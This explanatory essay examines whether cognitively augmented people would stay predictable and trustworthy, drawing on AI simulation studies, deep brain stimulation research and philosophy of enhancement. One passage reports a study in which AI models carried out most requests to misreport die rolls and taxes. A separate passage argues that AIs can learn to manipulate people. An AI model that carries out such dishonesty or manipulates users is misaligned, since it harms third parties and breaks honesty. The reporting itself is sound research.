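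A homeowner could take a while to notice that an upgrade has made a builder less cooperative. Over ten dealings, the share in which he cooperates will typically differ from his true rate by about 16 percentage points by chance, so the homeowner might put a fall of 30 points down to bad luck. Over twenty dealings the typical difference is about 11 points, and the change would be hard to miss, but hardly anybody hires the same builder twenty times. Customers who share their experiences would learn faster, unless he has an upgrade every year and their information is always about how he behaved before the latest one.

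How variable someone seems also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose the augmented builder always cooperates when the agreement is in writing and never otherwise, and that half of his agreements are in writing. An observer who knows this will score 0, while one who doesn't can do no better than forecast a 50% chance of cooperation each time, and will score 0.25 however long they watch. Forecasters call the ability to tell such occasions apart "resolution". So some of what looks like variability might disappear if augmented people had to disclose more about how they decide.

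A person can score well and still be bad to deal with. If the builder's rate of cooperation fell from 80% to 20%, the homeowner's score would return to 0.16 once she had adjusted her forecasts. He would be as predictable as before but a much worse builder to hire. A regulator would need to record the rate of cooperation as well as the score.

The Brier score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of how well AI agents forecast world events, gives the example of a Super Bowl forecast that put 55% on the Chiefs and 15% on the Seahawks, who won. Although the forecast included the right answer, it scored worse than no forecast. The penalty makes sense for dealings between people too. A homeowner who is wrongly sure of her builder will sign the contract, when she could have asked for a guarantee if she had admitted that she didn't know.

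### How predictable people are already

To say that augmentation has made people less predictable, we need to know how predictable they were before. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) probably provides the best baseline. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) what each person had said and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

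On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the results were as follows.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts such as age, sex and politics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
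| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A stranger usually knows little more than a person's demographics, and predictions from those were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Predictions from the interviews alone were much better, matching people's answers 87% as well as people matched their own when asked again. The study's first version reported the better-known figure of 85%, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. Much better models therefore seem to have brought only a small improvement, though the two versions may not have scored the same questions.

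Park and colleagues also asked the simulations of 200 people for probabilities and graded these with Brier scores, which measure squared error. Simulations built from the interview and surveys together had 28% less error than a forecast that always gave the overall spread of answers, while those built from demographic facts had 3% less. The probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance turned out right about 70% of the time. The remaining error came from people's own inconsistency and from differences between them that the simulations missed.

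The games test something closer to whether people keep agreements, and the simulations predicted people's choices in them poorly. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Interviews and surveys did not improve the forecasts, and no simulation came closer to people's choices than guessing the average.

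The simulations were poor at predicting individual people's choices across the games. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and those of their interview-based simulations was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the simulations got the overall rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma roughly right. In that game, 64% of people cooperated, compared with 68% to 75% of the simulations based on interviews, surveys or both.

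People were not very consistent in the games either. Their choices two weeks apart had a correlation of only 0.44. Perhaps they didn't think hard about small sums of money. But much of people's reliability in daily life may also come from contracts, courts and reputation, which are missing from a game like this. If so, augmented people could stay fairly reliable as long as those institutions still constrained them.

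Other studies are less encouraging about predicting individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations that, according to Park and colleagues, drew on more than 500 survey answers per person. These simulations were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for simulations that used only demographic facts and 62.9% for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, cautions that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. Many of the models predicted scores close to those typical of people in general.

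Groups are easier to predict than individuals. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* uses no individual interviews, yet it correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time on kinds of survey included in its training data. Observers might similarly learn how augmented people tend to behave long before they could predict any one of them.

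Binz and colleagues described a more ambitious project, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on the results of psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), these covered more than 10 million trials, about 60,000 participants and 160 tasks, and Centaur outperformed the best specialised model for each task. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that it also outperformed rival models on tasks outside its training data.

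*Not Even Wrong* objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that the model works like a human mind. This matters for augmentation, though it might not matter to a homeowner who only wants to know what her builder will do. Centaur generalises across tasks, but all of its evidence is about unaugmented people. If it has only learned patterns in their behaviour, there is no particular reason to expect it to work for people who think differently.

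Training a new model on augmented people would require data from many of them. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers. When trained on 25 people, it got 57.6% right, which is worse than always choosing the most common answer. Its accuracy rose to 66.9% with 100 people and 72.6% with 841. Today's implant users can't supply the data, because their devices don't make them smarter.

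### Who is observing whom

There are four relations to test, because ordinary and augmented people would each have to predict both their own group and the other. Most worries about predictability are about ordinary people trying to understand augmented ones.

| Observer | Person observed | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented | Unaugmented | The baseline, which is modest for individuals even with a two-hour interview |
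| Unaugmented | Augmented | Worse forecasts at first, with some recovery as observers learn |
| Augmented | Unaugmented | Possibly better forecasts than ordinary people make |
| Augmented | Augmented | Good forecasts if they share norms and methods, and possibly the worst of all if they don't |

McGeer observes that non-autistic people have as much trouble making sense of autistic people as the other way round, and argues that this is because the two groups don't share the same norms. She has no measurements to support this, but if she is right, being cleverer wouldn't be enough to make augmented people good at predicting everyone else. An adult with an implant would at least remember life without one, whereas someone enhanced as an embryo would not. If augmented people were much better at predicting others than others were at predicting them, they would have an advantage in every negotiation.

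McGeer's chess example suggests that augmented people might understand one another well, since experts can follow a game that baffles a beginner. But chess experts have all learned the same game, while two people who had merged with AI systems from rival companies might have little in common. Each would also be trying to predict a decision-maker that was trying to predict them.

A fair test would ask the same observers to forecast the same people before and after augmentation, with separate scores for values, abilities and agreements. It would have to last for months, so that observers had time to update their outdated picture of each person and any remaining rise in forecast error would show a more lasting loss of predictability. It would also need an unaugmented comparison group, because ordinary people change their answers too. Observers would have to beat a forecast that gave everybody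 the average, since otherwise they could score well without knowing anything about the person.

A test of predictability would need to include situations in which people could gain by breaking their word. *predictability is underrated*, an online essay, points out that being predictable makes it easy for others to plan around you, but that unpredictability is an advantage in a conflict. An augmented person might therefore be perfectly predictable while everyone's interests agreed, then do something nobody expected when those interests conflicted.

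## How augmentation could change behaviour and values

Suppose a builder does one honest job for a homeowner, has an augmentation, and then sends her a shocking bill for the next job. The augmentation may have changed what he wants. Or he may want what he always wanted, but now see a way to overcharge that he would once have missed. The bill may also be fair for reasons she can't follow. Perhaps an AI does his pricing, and the company behind it changed the AI overnight. And if he shares his thinking with someone else through a brain link, it may be unclear whether he was the one who decided.

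A regulator would need a different remedy for each of these. The amount of evidence also varies. Doctors have decades of experience with implants that might alter motives, but brain links close enough to share a decision are still hypothetical.

### Changed motives

Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that they did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. The best evidence on whether an implant can cause it comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS), which doctors use mostly for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a stimulator in the chest sends a weak current through them. *Losing Meaning* (2021), a philosophical paper on such treatments, explains that a remote control turns the device on and off and adjusts its settings. Neuralink's implant and NEO only read brain signals, so they provide little evidence about value drift. An implant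 that improved thinking directly would probably have to send signals into the brain, as DBS does.

Some deep brain stimulation patients have reported feeling alienated, more impulsive or "like a robot", and others have noticed changes in mood and libido. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case recorded on video and relates it to hypomania, a milder form of mania with unusual elation and activity. Someone in that state might well sign a contract they would normally refuse.

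Researchers dispute how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that theoretical writing about such changes went well beyond the evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that the review had weakened the case for such changes but not refuted it. They doubted that the trials Gilbert's group wanted could show whether stimulation changes personality directly. For example, a patient who can walk again after surgery might stop deferring to the wife who has run his life for ten years. She may say he has a new personality, but the stimulation itself may have changed only how he moves.

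In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021), Wilt, Merner and colleagues still listed the lack of randomised trials among the main limits of the research. Some of the newer data are reassuring. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), researchers asked 49 patients which of their characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners then rated those characteristics over time, and both groups gave higher ratings after DBS. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a smaller Australian study of 11 patients and their caregivers, in which some patients seemed to return to who they had been before the illness. Personality changed most where the disease was getting worse, which again makes it hard to attribute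 the changes to the device.

Less reassuringly, patients may not notice changes in their own personality. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (2023), patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar personality ratings before surgery. Afterwards, patients' self-ratings hardly changed, but their families saw more apathy and less restraint. On the disinhibition scale, where a higher score is worse, patients gave themselves 1.3 on average and their families gave them 4.85. The relatives may have rated them too harshly because they were tired. But if the relatives were right, these patients could sincerely make promises that they no longer had the self-control to keep.

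Impulsivity is the change researchers have studied most closely. Doctors often stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps the brain hold back an action while it decides. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (2024) reviews evidence that stimulating it can shorten this delay and lead to worse choices. Yet clinical studies consistently find that impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, become rarer after surgery. This may be partly because Parkinson's drugs can cause these disorders and many patients need less medication after surgery. Another review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), found few studies, with one article reporting an increase and another a decrease.

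The contradiction looks smaller if we separate quick movements from rash decisions. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* describes a task in which 19 patients had to respond to one signal and hold back at another. With the stimulator on, they reacted faster but also responded more often when they should have held back. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* (2024) reports that combining stimulation and drugs made 20 patients more impulsive in this sense, but had no detectable effect on how much evidence they gathered before deciding or on their willingness to wait for a larger reward.

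Willingness to wait matters more for keeping agreements, because someone who breaks one often gains something today but damages their reputation later. But researchers could easily miss a moderate effect in 20 patients. Deep brain stimulation patients also have a disease that can itself affect mood and personality, and the treatment doesn't aim to make them more intelligent. So the research gives good reason to think that a brain-stimulating device can change how people act, but we can't use it to estimate how often healthy people's values would drift.

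Brain emulation probably carries the greatest risk of value drift. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates the potential for value drift "much higher" for emulation than for the other approaches. Structures below the cortex strongly influence what people want, and they vary more in their physical make-up than the cortex does, so modelling them accurately would take much more work. A team in a hurry might therefore reproduce reasoning accurately but motivation only roughly. The developers would also fill many gaps by trial and error until the emulation seemed to work, a process very different from the childhood in which people's values form.

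An emulation could also change for ordinary reasons, but in much less calendar time. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would live through ten years of its own time in under four days. Most people's priorities shift over ten years, and their friends adjust along the way. The emulation's friends would have only days to adjust to a similar shift.

A child from a selected embryo has no earlier values to drift from, though other people might still find the child's temperament surprising. For adults, one speculative idea in Benson-Tilsen's essay is to use signalling molecules to restore a child's ability to learn. Children pick up values as well as words, so the treatment might also leave adults more impressionable.

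### Old values and new options

Augmentation can also change people's behaviour without changing their values, by enabling them to do things they couldn't do before. For example, a man may never have read his colleague's private letters because he is honourable, or only because they were kept in a locked drawer. If it was only the lock that stopped him, he may read them once he is able to open the drawer.

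Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compares human values to machine-learning systems. These systems learn from examples and often fail when conditions differ from those in the examples, a problem called distributional shift. An attacker can also fool them with an adversarial example, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that a program mistakes one object for another. Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of similar faults. He suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small and poorly marked range of situations. If they gained great power quickly, their values might give nearly random answers.

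He illustrates this with a computer game that turns out to have evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. It isn't clear whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first helps if the player never means to run it again, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy. Instinct gives little guidance, and leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. The question is hypothetical for most people, but an emulation that could copy itself might face some version of it right away.

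Dai also worries about sincere attempts to help people get what they want. An AI that searches for whatever a person likes best might find the equivalent of an adversarial example, such as a far more addictive kind of game or a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument.

Unlike an image classifier, a person can notice that a situation is strange and stop to think. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples fool classifiers with pictures close to the ones they learned from. Dai accepts that instinct and reasoning check each other to some extent. But both can go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to the conclusion they wanted. He suggests that cults succeed by exploiting this.

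An observer who has seen someone's values at work only under ordinary conditions has little basis for predicting what that person will do under extraordinary ones. A serious objection to calling the resulting behaviour a mistake is that values can't malfunction, since a person's own values are the standard for judging what is good for that person. Even if this is right, it doesn't help anyone predict the behaviour.

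Experiments on delegating tasks to AI show how much behaviour can depend on the options people have. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people in the United States reported ten die rolls that nobody else could see. They earned a cent for each point they reported, so honest reporting would earn about 35 cents and claiming ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a machine report for them and were randomly assigned a way of instructing it.

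| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose a set of examples that was honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

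The rates were very similar in a second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people like to think of themselves as honest, and that turning a dial towards profit lets them cheat without having to spell out the lie, as they would if they wrote rules. The figure of 15% may be a little unfair, since a participant who set the dial one notch away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead.

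Nobody had altered these people's values, yet an observer who knew how honest people were when they reported for themselves would have badly misjudged the honesty of the people with the dial. The stakes were tiny, and people may behave better or worse when they have more to gain. Still, a person who merges with an AI system will often give it goals rather than detailed rules, since detailed rules would defeat much of the purpose.

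Köbis and colleagues also tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people now instruct AI. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human and for an AI. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. That share did not clearly differ between instructions for the human and for the AI.

The difference was that AI models obeyed more often than human agents did. In the working-paper version of the study, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in a second game, where participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it in tax to the Red Cross. The best safeguard was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each user's instructions, but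 a company could hardly write one for every possible task. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all four and may refuse more often.

A dishonest employer has to find staff who will go along with him, and their reluctance is part of what makes firms trustworthy. Someone who merged with an AI would lose this check unless the AI's maker had built in a replacement. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of the participants in both games said they would rather do it themselves in future. People who had merged with an AI might find it hard to go back to doing tasks themselves.

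*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation improved behaviour in a game where players risk losing their money unless the group puts enough into a common pot. The paper also cites earlier research in which people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with another person. Perhaps people think more about the group when they set a policy in advance against a common danger, and more about themselves when they set a dial marked "profit". If so, an augmentation's design could affect its user's honesty as much as the user's character does.

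### Reasoning that others cannot follow

A person with good values and no new temptations might still become hard to deal with if they were much cleverer than everyone around them. Suppose an augmented engineer tells a town to close a bridge that looks sound. Her argument has forty steps, and the town's own engineers get lost at the tenth. She can give them a simpler version, but then they aren't judging her actual reasons. She could give them the same version if she wanted the bridge closed because her brother owned the ferry, so they couldn't use it to tell whether her motives were good.

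A capability gap is a difference in thinking ability between people who have to deal with each other. It is a problem even when nobody has done anything wrong. For example, a town that cannot tell an honest engineer from a corrupt one may refuse good advice or accept bad advice.

People already live with smaller gaps in understanding than augmentation might create. Patients can rarely follow a surgeon's reasoning, but other surgeons can, and some of them sit on licensing boards or give evidence in court. The danger is greatest when hardly anyone can check an expert's work. This is most likely soon after a new augmentation appears, when only a few people have it.

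Embryo selection would add little to this problem. Two people picked at random already differ by about 17 IQ points on average, more than twice the gain that sellers' own figures imply. A gain of 50 points would add much more, particularly for children who were already likely to be bright. Nobody knows at what point ordinary people would stop being able to follow augmented people's reasoning. It probably depends on the subject, since it is easier to check that a bridge has stayed up than that closing it was necessary.

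Inspecting a person's thinking directly would be useful, but nobody can yet do it well. Benson-Tilsen observes that human thinking is neither visible nor well understood, so people can't debug it as programmers debug code. An emulation might be an exception, because its operators could record every step and run it again. They could also put a copy in a test situation and watch what it did, without understanding why. An emulation might therefore be more predictable than any ordinary person to whoever held the recordings, while remaining no easier for everyone else to predict.

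### Influence from outside

Augmentation that depends on software gives other people a way to change the user's behaviour. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, researchers discussed a newer kind of deep brain stimulation that adjusts the current in response to the patient's brain signals. About 30% of them raised unwanted effects on personality and identity. One worried that the device could manipulate someone's personality and behaviour "either inadvertently or maliciously". The researchers also expected difficulty with patients who did not recognise that their mental state was affecting how well they functioned. They were describing worries rather than actual attacks, but such patients could not be relied on to notice or report an attack.

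A company can have a similar effect through an AI assistant, without directly altering the brain. Suppose an update leads an assistant to recommend a lawsuit in disputes where it used to recommend a phone call. A million people who habitually follow its advice would become more litigious within a day. Each would have what seemed a good reason to sue, and few would realise that they had changed.

Influence of this kind makes failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 builders each have a 2% chance of breaking a contract this month. If they act independently, about 20 will break one, and the number will almost never exceed 40. Now suppose they all follow the same assistant, which has a 2% chance each month of giving them all advice that leads them to break their contracts. In most months nobody will, but about one month in 50, all 1,000 will. The risk to any one customer is the same in both cases,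 and so is the expected Brier score of a customer who puts the chance at 2%. But insurers and courts that can handle 20 broken contracts might be overwhelmed by 1,000.

Shared assistants could also make people easier to predict. If everybody asked the same system how to word a complaint or what to think of a tax proposal, their complaints and opinions might become more alike. Observers could then predict fairly well what other people would do by asking the system the same question. A test that scored forecasts one person at a time would record this as an improvement, but it would not show the risk of many people making the same mistake at once when the shared advice was wrong. Regulators would need to measure how far people's errors coincide as well as how often they occur.

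The influence might also be deliberate. Dai argues that AIs can learn to manipulate people more easily than to defend them, because a manipulator can simply measure whether the target was persuaded. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has defined that difference well. Cutting people off from outside contact would protect them, but it would also end the conversations through which their moral views develop. Dai expects people with complicated or uncertain values to be at a disadvantage against AIs with simple goals.

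This leaves out some of the defenders' advantages. They don't have to judge every message, because a government can ban a whole practice, such as secretly paying an assistant's maker to favour one product. But such a ban works only if someone can discover the payment, and people who have come to like the product may not feel they have a reason to complain.

Emulations and implants with updatable software have the same weakness as assistants. Genes can't be updated remotely, but if many clinics chose embryos using the same genetic score, and selecting for it had an unwelcome side effect on temperament, many of the children would share that effect. The company that supplied the score could not undo it.

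### Linked brains and shared decisions

If two people's brains exchange signals, an observer may not know whose decision to predict. Suppose Anna and Ben have such a link and Anna agrees to sell you her house. A feeling of confidence that began in Ben's brain may have persuaded her. A week later Ben turns against the sale, and Anna no longer wants it either, but she can't tell whether the reluctance is hers or his. You could insist on dealing with her while the link was off, but once it was back on she would not be quite the same person who made the promise.

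Companies also make decisions that belong to no single person, but people can do business with them because companies keep minutes and have someone who signs on their behalf. Two linked brains would have no record of their joint decisions unless someone designed the link to keep one.

The same doubt arises when a person decides together with a machine. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, examines it with a mathematical model. The model assumes that surgeons could add a brain organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a person's brain. It compares this with a brain-computer interface (BCI) and with a combination of the two. The paper includes no patient data, so its results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

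| Augmentation | Processing capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Limited | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Unlimited | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
| BCI | Unlimited | None | Limited |
| Organoid and BCI | Unlimited | Controlled | Unlimited |

Kitamura assumes that the risk to a person's identity grows with the size of the organoid, and that any thinking that settles whether consent is valid must take place in the user's own brain. In the model, the ability to give authentic consent rises with the brain's capacity and with the flow of information between brain and machine. The brain has to handle that flow, so the flow can't exceed the brain's capacity. The brain alone therefore sets the upper limit on consent, however powerful the machine becomes. If the machine weighs ten thousand clauses of a contract and the user can take in twenty, the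 user has given authentic consent to only those twenty.

Combining the two methods is meant to avoid this problem. Suppose the brain supplies one unit of capacity and the user needs ten. Organoids alone would have to supply the other nine, but if a BCI supplies five, the organoids only have to supply four, which poses less risk to identity. Kitamura concludes that the combination balances the two dangers.

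This balance would be hard to keep, because the ceiling on consent rises only if the organoids keep growing, and by assumption the risk to identity grows with them. If the user later needed 100 units and divided the extra work in the same proportions, the organoids would go from 4 units to 44. In Kitamura's scenario, AI improves exponentially and people augment themselves just enough to keep up, so the organoids could never stop growing.

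The model also counts the organoid's consent as the user's own, which is doubtful if the organoid is large enough to threaten the user's identity. It also assumes that BCIs pose no risk to identity, since Kitamura considers only the risk from organoids. The dispute over DBS suggests that this may understate the risk from BCIs that stimulate the brain. But the ceiling on consent is useful even without the rest of the model, and it applies equally to someone without an implant who approves an AI assistant's recommendations.

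Some people may be glad not to know who made a decision. In the die experiment, the participants who used the dial cheated most, and the dial let them avoid stating the lie. People with linked brains might use similar doubt about who decided, each sincerely believing that the idea came from the other.

### How far shared human nature would help

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that augmented humans would pose no major "human alignment" problem because they would have the same emotions as other people and essentially the same brain architecture. An AI differs enormously from people in its motives and thinking, even if its makers have trained it to sound human, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect so large a difference between ordinary people and modestly smarter ones. The enhanced researchers they envisage would also never have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger.

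In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a related idea, which he calls augmentation. One could start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, instead of trying to give a machine good motives. This is attractive because people have long experience of judging one another's characters and almost none of judging a machine's, so they would at least know what to look for at the start.

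The argument is persuasive for small biological gains, since they would leave a child well within the familiar human range. But shared brain architecture guarantees less than it seems to. A brain injury can change someone's character dramatically while leaving most of that architecture in place, and ruthless people share it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and that the usual difficulty of getting people to act in others' interests would matter far more in a group building a superintelligence. They expect to manage these problems by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in an institution with good incentives.

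Dai's argument makes it harder to choose whom to augment. Candidates would have shown their altruism under ordinary conditions and with ordinary abilities. That is good evidence of how they will behave in similar conditions, but enhancement would take them beyond those. Shared human nature doesn't remove this problem, because Dai's argument is about people with normal brains.

Larger genetic changes raise a further doubt, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain and did not, the change probably harms reproduction or does nothing for it. So if intelligence is useful, a simple way to increase it may have a hidden drawback. The drawback may be trivial now, such as a need for more food, and modern technology offers options that evolution never had. But it could also affect temperament. The worry applies mainly to genomes far outside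 the natural range, which embryo selection alone would not produce.

Shared architecture protects less as more of the thinking comes from something other than an ordinary brain.

| Route | What stays human | What could still make the person hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | The whole brain and a human childhood | A side effect that many children share |
| Extensive genetic engineering | A brain that grows in the usual way and a human childhood | Untried combinations of genes and a wide capability gap |
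| AI assistant | The user's brain | New options, and advice that a supplier can change |
| Implant that stimulates the brain | Most of the brain | Changed motives, and settings that someone else may control |
| Linked brains | Each brain, though not all of its inputs | Doubt about who decided |
| Brain emulation | Whatever the scan and the model capture | Value drift, great speed and later editing |

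The argument therefore supports merging with an AI much less strongly than it supports the modest biological enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Someone who merges with an AI keeps a human brain and its usual emotions. But if the machine came to do nearly all the thinking, as Shulman expected, those emotions would have less and less influence on what the pair did.

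## Whether augmentation would lead to conflict

The gravest prediction about augmentation is that enhanced and unenhanced people would end up enslaving or killing one another. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) make this prediction in *Protecting the Endangered Human*. They expect human cloning to lead to attempts to produce "better" children by altering genes. If those attempts succeed, they argue, a new species or subspecies of human will appear, and its members would probably regard ordinary people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might see this coming and kill them first. They therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction and want a treaty to ban them.

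People who expect augmentation to lead to conflict rely mostly on historical evidence. In the 2000 article *The Man on the Moon Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*, Annas cites the Crusades and argues that people have long justified killing by labelling an enemy as subhuman. He fears that they would do the same on a worse scale if genetic engineering produced a "better" kind of human. But the Crusaders and their enemies were biologically the same. Their history shows that people can turn almost any difference into a reason to kill, but it provides little evidence about whether a difference in genes or intelligence would be especially dangerous.

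In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama asks what will happen to political equality once biotechnology can "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". He argues that liberal democracy depends on an essence all humans share, which he calls Factor X, and that enhancement might alter it unintentionally. In their introduction to *Human Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Savulescu point out that he leaves Factor X undefined. This makes his warning hard for regulators to use, because nobody could tell them whether a particular implant or gene affected it.

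Other writers think the danger is overstated. Fenton (2008) argues in *Genetic enhancement* that anyone who appeals to human rights against a technology must show that a violation will actually occur, and that Annas hasn't shown this. Ronald Bailey argues in *The Case for Enhancing People*, an essay in The New Atlantis, that existing political institutions already let very different people live together in peace and would do the same for enhanced and unenhanced people.

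A war would also require augmented and unaugmented people to form opposing sides, a step missing from the prediction. The first children from selected or edited embryos would have unenhanced parents, grandparents and teachers, and could marry anybody. People who rely on AI assistants differ from their neighbours only by degree, so it would be hard to divide them into camps. Large differences in ability already exist, and they rarely determine who fights whom. One of the nearest precedents is Cambodia in the 1970s, where the Khmer Rouge singled out teachers, doctors and other educated people for killing. But several of the leaders responsible had studied in Paris, so even there the division was political.

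So the species argument describes a possible conflict but gives little reason to expect one. A better argument would have to explain why people who had lived together peacefully would stop. They might stop because they lost their equal rights, or because one side could gain by attacking before the other grew stronger.

### Equal rights and unequal ability

The philosopher Daniel Wikler describes a future in which enhanced people take away other people's rights out of kindness. Governments already restrict some adults with serious cognitive impairments, for example by stopping them from voting, making certain financial decisions or moving about freely, and most people accept this as protection. Wikler asks what would happen if a large enhanced population were as far above ordinary people in cognitive ability as ordinary people are above those adults. Bostrom and Savulescu read him as tentatively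 answering that enhanced people might, under some circumstances at least, have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes a blunter passage from Wikler's chapter, in which Wikler answers "In a word: yes" to the question of whether enhanced people would be within their rights to deprive others of theirs.

He begins by observing that a person with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but be unable to cope in a city, because the majority have arranged the city to suit themselves. This makes it dangerous for anyone who finds it hard to follow. Enhanced people might rearrange the world in the same way. They might, for example, write tenancy agreements with 300 clauses because they could take them in at a glance. A tenant who handles her own affairs well today might then lose money every month, until a well-meaning court appointed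 somebody to sign for her.

Wikler considers two views of competence. On the first, competence is a threshold. A voter or tenant needs to understand certain things, and those who understand them now will still understand them after other people are enhanced. On the second, competence is relative, and people lose it by falling too far behind the majority. Wikler's farm example suggests that people could lose competence on the first view too, because how much a tenant needs to understand depends on what her landlord is allowed to put in the lease. A government could keep leases, ballots and bank forms simple enough for ordinary people, at some inconvenience to everyone else. But Wikler doesn't think people have a natural right to surroundings that suit their abilities, and an enhanced majority might become unwilling to put up with the inconvenience.

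Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, answers him from classical liberalism. This tradition lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent ones for their own good, but Gentzel argues that it would still protect ordinary people in an enhanced society.

Hanson applies Wikler's question to people who favour paternalism now. He asks whether those who think superior minds are justified in running other people's lives would let far superior minds run theirs. The first reader to reply wrote only "No." One reply is weak evidence, but many people who lost the right to vote would probably feel the same, and some of them would resist.

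Guardianship would also be harder to supervise than it is today. A guardian who sells an old man's house now answers to a judge who can understand the sale, and the man's daughter can complain if the price looks wrong. In Wikler's future, the daughter might need a guardian too, and the judge might be the guardian's friend and have the same enhancement.

### Whether enhanced people would count for more

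Wikler's guardians act for the benefit of the people they restrict. More troublingly, enhanced people might be entitled to harm others for their own benefit, as most people think humans may harm animals in medical research. Whether they would be depends on moral status, which is how much a being counts in its own right compared with other beings. A cat has more moral status than a rock, and most people think a person has more than a cat.

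In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than the rest of us. He treats being a person as a threshold, reached by anyone who can reason about what to do, answer to others for their actions and hold others to account. Some people do this well and others badly, but all of them have the same status. Improving these abilities further would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan accepts that there might be a higher threshold that nobody has imagined, but sees no reason to believe in one until somebody can describe it.

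In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replies that thresholds don't have to be final. A language school might test applicants and put them in beginners', intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences within the intermediate class don't matter, but someone whose Spanish improves enough moves up. Similarly, all human beings might belong in one class of moral status, with another above it for what he calls post-persons.

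Agar also offers an explanation for why nobody can describe the higher class. If it depends on a kind of reasoning that ordinary people can't do, they can't fully understand it either, since anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, however haltingly. Agar suggests deferring to enhanced beings who could reason this way. He similarly defers to mathematicians, who have persuaded him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

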